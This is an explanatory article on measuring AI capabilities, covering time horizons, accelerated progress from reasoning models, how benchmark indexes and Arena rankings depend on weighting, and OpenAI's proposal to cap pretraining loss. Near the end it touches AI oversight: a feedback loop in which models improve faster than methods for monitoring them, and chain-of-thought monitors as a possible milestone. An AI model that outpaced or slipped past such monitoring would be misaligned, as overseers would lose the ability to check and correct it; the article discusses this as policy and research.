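Fields can thus be at different levels but improve at the same rate. If computer use has a horizon 50 times shorter and both horizons double every four months, computer use needs between five and six doublings to reach the other group's present level. It is therefore about two years behind, which matches METR's estimate. Driving improves at a different rate. Its horizon doubles every 20 months and so grows by about half in a year, while a horizon that doubles every three months, as in contest mathematics, grows sixteenfold.

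METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, which is some evidence that progress happens in parallel across fields rather than in isolated breakthroughs. But METR needed benchmarks with public scores, and people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were mostly missing from the benchmarks it used.

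A time horizon makes little sense in some fields. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that small decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would overstate the model's ability with video. A question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it, so length is a poor guide to difficulty. Pay was also a poor guide in a set of freelance programming jobs, where it had no significant connection with whether OpenAI's o1 could do a job.

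The variation is large even within ordinary computer work. Epoch AI gives the example of the OSWorld benchmark, where the typical task takes a person under two minutes. The best systems at the time completed little more than 40% of the tasks, compared with about 73% for people. Yet AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

### Where progress has sped up

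If abilities improve at their own rates, a change in training methods may speed up some without affecting others. The clearest case came in late 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly from the next six months.

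The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all accelerated. The best fit across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, with the second starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means a constant doubling time. Other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

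A single straight line best fitted progress on WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to write working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change of pace.

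The three measures that sped up are not independent confirmations of the acceleration, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and a developer can reward a model for getting it right. Epoch AI itself warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks without such checks.

Even the measures that accelerated did so by different amounts. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and the time horizon 40% faster that October. A single index can also hide which abilities sped up. If four abilities each gain one point a month and one of them speeds up to five, their average gain doubles to two points a month, although the other three are improving at the same rate as before.

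### Research work and the problem of measuring it

Much of the recent measurement concerns AI research itself, because systems that can do it could speed up the development of their successors. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Part of the difficulty is the length of the tasks required. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, testers need both shorter tasks and longer ones that it usually fails. When METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but they require paying experts to spend days or weeks on each one.

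The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but it is striking that systems that can do long programming jobs didn't design one useful test.

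METR also spent August to October inside Anthropic, studying internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. It added that the index behind the estimate measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

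OpenAI's figures come from its researchers' actual work. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Success rates also varied by kind of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

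In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam puts the 80%-success horizon on real work at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolating from ECI scores to METR's scale gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

The gap is real, but some of it comes from how METR measures task length. METR uses the time a task takes capable people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the code may need as little as a tenth of that. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that they may choose different and perhaps harder ones as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. The rest of the gap probably reflects the difference between clean tasks with a clear test of success and messy tasks without one.

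A trial by Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. It gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although Fable and Astra have the highest scores on its index.

### General ability or many small advances

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, long before there were language models to measure. Yudkowsky held that a system with better general methods of thinking could improve at almost everything, including improving itself, and might quickly overtake the rest of the world. One of his main reasons was human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but people can build spacecraft, even though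 our ancestors were never selected for that ability. A modest change in a general ability seems to have made humans more capable in many fields at once.

Hanson thought "intelligence" was mostly a name for a large collection of skills and tools. Such a collection improves through many small innovations by many people in many places, and others soon copy or buy the good ones. He therefore thought one team with one insight was unlikely to leave everyone else behind. He also explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently, by people's ability to pass on what they had learned, which let discoveries pile up over thousands of generations.

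*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, describes a similar picture. In it, AI is a growing set of services, each doing a limited job, such as translating, designing a circuit or testing a program. Some services develop new ones. Together they could eventually do everything people can do without any single system crossing a threshold. This progress could still be very fast, because it includes the automation of AI research.

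Yudkowsky and Hanson interpreted DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero differently. In 2017 it learned Go without any human games and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general method could outdo years of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that it had done so in only one narrow game.

The evidence from language models partly supports both views. Training on a huge range of text improved many abilities at once, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than the idea of separately built tools. But the improvement took years of heavy spending by several companies, and the later gains from reinforcement learning were concentrated where rewards were easy to define. With reasoning models, one change of method sped up progress on several measures together, though the evidence for this comes mostly from mathematics and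 code. A similar acceleration in work that can't be scored automatically would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

That distinction is central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a forecaster can't apply the doubling time of a coding horizon to management or to choosing research directions. They also think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Kapoor told reporters that the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks were no surprise, and that much more work was needed to understand them.

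AI systems' judgment may still catch up with their other skills. Computer use was far behind mathematics in 2025 but was improving at a similar rate, and judgment might follow the same pattern a few years later. Better coding agents could also help developers find ways to train and test judgment. But a program can usually check the result of a computer-use task, such as whether the right file ended up in the right folder, and judgment lacks such a check. The 2025 trends are therefore weak evidence that open-ended work will catch up on the same schedule.

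### Why the slowest necessary ability can set the date

Some milestones need several abilities, so AI systems reach them only when the last of those abilities is good enough. Suppose a job consists of tasks that take a person 32 hours, and an AI system needs a 32-hour horizon in each of three abilities to do the job alone. The starting points and rates below are invented.

| Ability | Horizon now | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Ready after |
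|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 hours | 2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Computer use | 30 minutes | 6 | 4 months | 24 months |
| Judgment | 4 hours | 3 | 20 months | 60 months |

The system can do the job after 60 months. Computer use is the weakest ability today, but judgment is ready last because it improves more slowly. If coding improved twice as fast, it would be ready after four months instead of eight, but the system still couldn't do the job until month 60. If judgment improved twice as fast, the system could do the job after 30 months. METR similarly argues that the date when AI research is automated will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires.

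Uncertainty pushes the date back further. Suppose a milestone needs five abilities, and each has an 80% chance of being good enough by 2030. If one general ability drives them all, they succeed or fail together, and the milestone also has an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Two forecasters who agree about every ability could therefore disagree by almost 50 percentage points about the milestone because only one of them believes in a general ability.

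The ability that AI is slowest to develop matters less when people can supply it. A company doesn't have to wait for AI with good judgment if its employees can choose the projects and agents can do the rest. If agents do 90% of the work ten times as fast and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the job takes 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the original time, so it gets done about five times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only ten times as fast, because people would still need a tenth of the original time. A large speed-up can therefore come years before full automation, and METR's researchers found that Anthropic's staff already worked this way, with AI mainly as an assistant.

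## How combining tests into one index decides the order

A single score for a whole system combines abilities that improve at different rates, so somebody must decide how much each one counts. In the earlier example, system A scored 90, 70 and 60 on three tests, and system C scored 70, 85 and 50. With equal weights, A averages 73.3 and C averages 68.3. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, A averages 72 and C averages 75. If tests 1 and 3 have equal weights, the systems tie when test 2 has half the total weight.

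Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the choice of tests determines how much each skill counts. Suppose the tester adds two more tests of the skill that test 2 measures, and A and C each repeat their test 2 scores on them. An equally weighted average of all five tests puts C ahead by 75 to 72, just as the unequal weights did.

### Letting the tests vote

One way to avoid weights might be to treat the tests as voters and the systems as candidates. Each test ranks the systems, and a rule turns these rankings into one overall order. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can have every property we would want. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI. With at least three systems and three tests, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

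- The rule works for any set of rankings that the tests might produce.
- It always gives a consistent order, which places every pair (ties are allowed) and never goes round in a circle.
- If every test puts one system above another, so does the overall order.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how each test ranks those two, whatever other systems are on the list.
- No single test decides every comparison on its own.

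The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, causes most of the trouble. It forces the rule to settle each pair separately, and the obvious way to do that is by majority. But majorities can go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a real case from a formal logic exam, with three measures of performance as the voters:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
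|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The team looked for such circles in MMLU, the collection of exam questions that includes this subject, and found them in 51 of its 57 subjects.

Rank points avoid circles but break the fourth condition. Suppose three tests rank three new systems in the order P, Q, R, and two tests rank them Q, R, P. If each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, Q gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points and P gets 3 × 2 = 6, so Q wins. If R drops out, P wins, because three of the five tests rank it above Q.

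R is worse than Q on every test, so nobody who could have Q would choose R. But R ranks between Q and P on the two tests where P loses to Q, so P falls two points behind Q on each of them instead of one.

Gordienko and colleagues show the same effect in MMLU's world history results. They ranked 15 models by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity, and Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Because Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, Claude dropped a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. In the new overall ranking, GPT-3.5 came fourth and Claude fifth. Additions like this reversed the order of some pairs of models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

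Every method of ranking has to give something up:

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A consistent order |
| Rank points | Independence from other systems |
| Using one test only | The influence of all the other tests |
| Dominance | An answer for every pair |
| Averaging scores | Reliance on rankings alone, so the theorem doesn't apply |

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), on comparing optimisation algorithms, criticises the usual aim of one total order and works with partial orders instead.

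The first condition is also open to question, because real tests don't produce every possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues examine cases where the models can be placed along a line so that scores on each measure peak at one model and fall with distance from it in either direction. Majority voting then never produces a circle if the number of measures is odd. On questions about human ageing, the line runs from one version of GPT-4 through another to GPT-3.5. The model at one end ranks first on accuracy, the model at the other end on speed, and the model in the middle on brevity. So systems can fit on one line even when different tests rank opposite ends highest.

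Across many combinations of models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. When the measures were three versions of accuracy, the order was always consistent. With one version of accuracy plus speed and brevity, it was consistent 81% of the time. Most of the combinations had only three to five models, and longer lists give more chances for a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

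### What averaging scores assumes

An average reflects how far apart the scores are. Each system's average depends only on its own scores, so adding another system can't reverse the order of two existing ones. But averaging requires assuming that a point on one test is worth a fixed number of points on another.

Changing a test can alter that exchange rate even if the systems stay in the same order on that test. Suppose each question on tests 1 and 3 has four options, and someone replaces 60% of the correct answers in the answer key with random ones. Every system now gets about a quarter of the altered questions right by luck. On test 1, A scores 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 25 = 51 and C scores 43. On test 3, A scores 39 and C scores 35. A still beats C on both, but by 8 points and 4 points instead of 20 and 10. With test 2 unchanged, C now leads the equal average by 54.3 to 53.3.

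Scoring rules have similar effects. AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% but fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks. Either figure could go into an average. Zhang and Hardt add that gains may be easier on some tests than on others, so an average of raw scores rewards work on the easier ones.

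In some indexes, a model's average also depends on which other models are included. The Artificial Analysis index includes AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that compares models with each other and gives them chess-style ratings. These ratings can change when new models are added. Artificial Analysis (2026) adjusted the scale in September to make the ratings more stable.

### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

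Zhang and Hardt measured how far irrelevant changes could move real rankings. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they searched for the mixture of random answers that would disturb the order most. They also measured diversity, which is 0 if every test ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are no more alike than chance. Here are three of the seven:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the list |
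|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

SuperGLUE and GLUE consist of similar language tasks, while the Open LLM Leaderboard mixed mathematics, science and common sense. Across the benchmarks, task diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs that changed order.

These are worst cases, and the search could randomise nearly all of a test's answers. Even when at least half the answers on every test stayed the same, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could change order, and one model could move by 45% of the list's length.

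The pair also studied 11 benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat the others. They started with the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. On more than half of these benchmarks, adding certain weaker models could move one of the leaders by at least half the length of the list. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61, partly because many scores were missing.

When tests agree, almost any weights give the same order, but the index is then close to being a single test. When tests disagree, the order depends on the weights, and this is likely in an index of general ability because it should cover many different skills.

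### The September 2026 revisions

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index showed this sensitivity in September 2026, when the firm revised it twice within days of GPT-6 Astra's launch. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by Turkey's national broadcaster, gives the scores under each version:

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Weight of private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
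| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 20% |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 | 40% |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 45% |

A five-point lead disappeared although the two models had not changed. Both scores fell because the new tests were harder. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that version 4.0 had likewise lowered the top score from 73 to 50 in January.

The revisions changed Astra's position relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even more. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the firm as saying that Astra "sits beside" Sol. Astra was four points ahead of Sol under version 4.2 and six points ahead under version 4.3.

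Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, because leading models had saturated it. It added AA-Briefcase, in which models work on projects that would take people weeks, and GDP.pdf, which asks questions about 4,592 pages of professional documents. Version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA and a harder edition of Terminal-Bench.

Some of the added tests favoured Astra, but Anthropic's models led AA-Briefcase, which had 15% of the weight in version 4.3. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 33.2% to 26.2% on GDP.pdf and by 59.1% to 52.0% on the new Terminal-Bench. Each of these two tests had a weight of 10%, so each added about 0.7 points to Astra's total relative to Fable's.

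Changes to the older tests also mattered. In June, GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, had the largest weight of any test, at 20% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra did worse on it than Sol had, but by version 4.3 the test's weight had fallen to 10%.

Artificial Analysis said it made the revisions to get more realistic tasks, less saturation, and more private tests, which developers can't train on. It had been preparing version 5 for months and had deliberately kept the index stable through recent launches, but decided that progress was too fast to wait. It also said that each change was justified on its own merits.

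Some software developers objected online to the timing of the revision. They suspected that the firm had changed the index because Astra's score looked wrong, and argued that it is unscientific to change a measure after seeing its results. Others replied that Astra was obviously better than Sol, so the old index needed fixing. One suggested updating the index on a fixed schedule.

The critics have a point even if every change was an improvement. A firm that looks for faults only when a result surprises it will keep the faults that produce expected results, and the index will drift towards what people already believe. A fixed schedule for changes would prevent this, but saturated tests would sometimes stay in the index for months.

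The case for private tests is stronger. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training to bring it to first place. They did this for every model on two benchmarks and took the median:

| Ranking method | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 13 | 16 |
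| Average win rate against other models | 22 | 44.5 |

An average score is easier to rig than an average win rate, because a huge gain on one test can make up for mediocre results on several others, while a win rate can't go above 100% on any test. Win rates protect best against rigging but are also the most exposed to irrelevant entrants, because they normally give the same order as rank points, and a weak new entrant can change that order. Private tests make an average score harder to rig without this exposure, but outsiders can't check the questions.

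### Version 5

Version 5 followed on 27 October. Private tests and tests with private answers now had 60% of the weight.

| Test | Weight | Number of tasks | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 91 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 5% | 657 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 15% | 132 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
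| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 10% | 66 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 70 | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 15% | 3,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The index no longer included tests that had made up 54% of it in June. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, GPT-6 Astra second with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol third with 55. Fable 5.1 was not in the top three, so it can't have scored more than 55. In under two months, revisions to the index had moved Fable 5.1 from five points ahead of Astra to about two or more points behind.

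According to Artificial Analysis, the leader was 3 points ahead of the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) under version 4.3 and 12 points ahead under version 5. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its developer had not yet released the weights.

Opus 5.5's lead also depends on the weights. It beat Astra 46% to 42% on FrontierCode but lost 59% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would add about 1.6 points to Opus's total and about 2.6 to Astra's, which would cancel a one-point lead.

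The firm acknowledges on its methodology page that the index may not suit every use, but says it is a more useful overall comparison than any other metric. That could well be true for a buyer whose work resembles the mix of tests. The tests are mainly text-based and in English, so the index is less useful for choosing a model to read scanned forms in Hindi.

### Ratings from users' votes

Arena's leaderboard has no list of tests and no published weights, but the mix of requests users bring still determines how much each skill counts. If half the users asked for poems, half the votes would depend on writing.

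Its statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each AI model one strength and assumes that the difference between two models' strengths determines how often one beats the other. It therefore cannot represent circular preferences. If users preferred P to Q, Q to R, and R to P by equal margins, all three would get the same rating, and the ratings would not show the pattern.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found a different problem in data from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models during the first three months of 2025. Academic laboratories had no private models.

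Picking the best of several results raises a rating even if the versions are equally good. The team showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions that differed were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The ratings of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, so a difference of 17 is unsurprising. But a company that can choose will publish the higher rating. If errors follow a bell curve with that margin, the higher rating of two identical copies will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink both figures. A company testing versions that differ also learns which one Arena's users like best.

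Companies also received unequal amounts of Arena data. Google received an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from 0% to 70%, the win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits for other tasks were limited, which suggests that the models mainly learned what Arena's users like.

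Arena had also stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to users but listed only 47 as retired. Ratings depend on chains of comparisons between models, so removing some models can leave others poorly connected and their ratings less reliable.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to Arena about how rarely its models appeared. Their criticism therefore deserves a careful reading, but anyone could repeat the experiment with identical copies. The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, limit the number of private versions, show models to users more evenly, apply the same removal rules to all companies, and list every model it removes.

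In December 2024, after Cohere's complaint, Arena committed to showing models at a consistent rate, but the rates were still very uneven in early 2025. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

None of the models at the top of the leaderboard in November 2026 existed during the study, so its figures don't show how accurate today's ratings are. Arena's separate boards for web development and agents make the hidden weights less important, because users can look up ratings for the kind of work they need. However, these boards don't prevent a company from publishing only its best result.

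### Checking whether an order holds

Publishing the weights is the simplest remedy, and Artificial Analysis already does it. A buyer who cares mostly about coding can then recalculate the index with different weights. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) goes further and offers voting rules that rank systems according to users' preferences.

A publisher can also test whether the order stays the same under other weights. A leads C exactly when 20 times the weight of test 1 plus 10 times the weight of test 3 is more than 15 times the weight of test 2. If every combination of weights is equally likely, A leads in 26/35 of them, or 74%. This share is more informative than either average, and it would be 100% if A dominated C.

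Some benchmarks already check whether different weights would change their rankings. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial tasks, averages nine measures equally. Language models judge six of them, so these judgments have two-thirds of the weight. Reducing their share to half barely changed the order, and the top three and top five stayed the same. *DashArena* (2026) compares eight models at building interactive data displays. When it gave every topic equal weight, only two models swapped places, and their margins of error already overlapped.

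Both benchmarks cover a single kind of work, so their rankings should be fairly stable. A general index's ranking would probably be less stable under the same checks, so the checks are more necessary there.

If the tests disagree too much for a full ranking, a shortlist may still be possible. Gordienko and colleagues suggest first checking whether majority votes between pairs of models give a consistent order. If not, the next step is to look for one model that beats every other. If there is none, the shortlist is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. The researchers tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems. Forty had a consistent order, 21 more had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist.

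The last remedy is to report ties. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed several of GPT-6 Astra's scores after publishing them. A spokesperson said that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that when an index weights its tests equally, the smallest test contributes the most chance variation. In version 5, the 40 physics problems together have a weight of 10%, the same as the 1,000 expert questions. For a model that gets 60% right, chance in which questions were chosen gives a standard error of about 7.7 points on the physics test and 1.5 points on the expert questions.

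Artificial Analysis estimated the margin of error for version 4.2 at under one point either way. But it based that figure on repeated runs of the same questions, so the figure doesn't account for how much the scores would change with different questions. Opus 5.5 and Astra scored 58 and 57, so they should probably share first place.

If a gap of one point counts as a tie, a model scoring 58 ties with one scoring 57, which ties with one scoring 56, but the first and third don't tie. Any line a publisher draws between tiers will separate two models that are practically equal. Publishers can avoid drawing that line by giving each model a range of possible places, such as "first to third".

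## Pretraining loss as a single yardstick

Someone has to choose and weight the tests in an index of benchmarks, and the best models soon saturate it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by pretraining loss, which measures how well their models predict text before reinforcement learning begins and seems to avoid both problems. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers use this measure to set shared limits on how far they go.

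### Predicting the next word

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure loss, a tester takes text the model was not trained on, reveals it one token at a time, and records the probability the model had assigned to the token that came next.

Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into a cup", each word is one token, and two models have already seen the first four words. They give the remaining three words these probabilities:

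| Next word | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| into | 50% | 60% |
| a | 25% | 30% |
| cup | 40% | 75% |

The penalty for each word is the natural logarithm of its probability with the sign reversed. A probability of 100% has no penalty, 50% has a penalty of 0.69 and 25% has one of 1.39. The loss is the average penalty:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The weaker model's loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.92) / 3 = 1.00, and the stronger model's is (0.51 + 1.20 + 0.29) / 3 = 0.67.

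Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale, as e^loss. It is about 2.7 for the weaker model and 1.9 for the stronger one. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, 2026), and a perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction. OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", which is the loss.

No model can get a loss of 0 on ordinary text. The sentence about tea could have continued with "the" or "her" instead of "a", and the earlier words don't determine which. Some of the loss therefore comes from unpredictability in the text itself, and nobody knows how much.

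Pachocki also calls a language model a compressor, because predicting text well is equivalent to storing it in little space. A program that uses the model's predictions can store a token in about one bit if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and in about two bits if the probability was 25%. Cutting the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would make the stored file 23% smaller.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki's main claim is that pretraining creates a model's abilities, while prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring them out. The evidence is a list of what OpenAI's models could do as their loss fell. The company measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5* explains that the company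 uses private text because public test questions often leak into training data.

The middle column below converts each loss into a typical probability, meaning the probability that would produce that loss if the model assigned it to every correct token. The conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Loss | Typical probability | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
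| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects transformative abilities |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. According to Pachocki in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, after the upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks research on training methods could change just as suddenly, perhaps in 2027.

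These abilities could not be predicted from the loss, as Pachocki says. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an older online comment, makes the same complaint about GPT-3. Nobody could have known from the loss alone that a model at 0.80 on the text collection researchers then used would be useful, while one at 0.90 would be largely useless. Researchers can rank models by loss, but they still have to test them to find out what they can do.

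It is also hard to tell how much of the mathematical progress came from the lower loss because, as thezvi points out, nearly everything about these models improves over time. Release dates create the same problem for correlations between benchmarks. To isolate the effect of loss, OpenAI would have to give the same later training to pretrained models with different losses and compare how well they do mathematics.

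Still, loss stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. Most modern benchmarks would be far too hard for GPT-2, and GPT-4 largely saturated the ones from GPT-2's time, but a tester can measure the loss of both models on the same text. Loss may also be a better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, well below what outsiders had assumed, so a limit on computing power could have missed them.

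The case for limits rests on a feedback loop, which OpenAI's Boaz Barak summarised in a post that thezvi quotes. Clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas. Pachocki fears that this loop could improve models faster than the methods for monitoring them improve. Developers would therefore commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until those methods reached an agreed milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

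Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and arguing against using loss alone as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

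Kaplan compared the losses that OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o's typical probability for the correct token was 40.5% and o3's was 40.6%, yet their capability scores are 22 points apart. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, though their scores differed less, at 130, 133 and 140.

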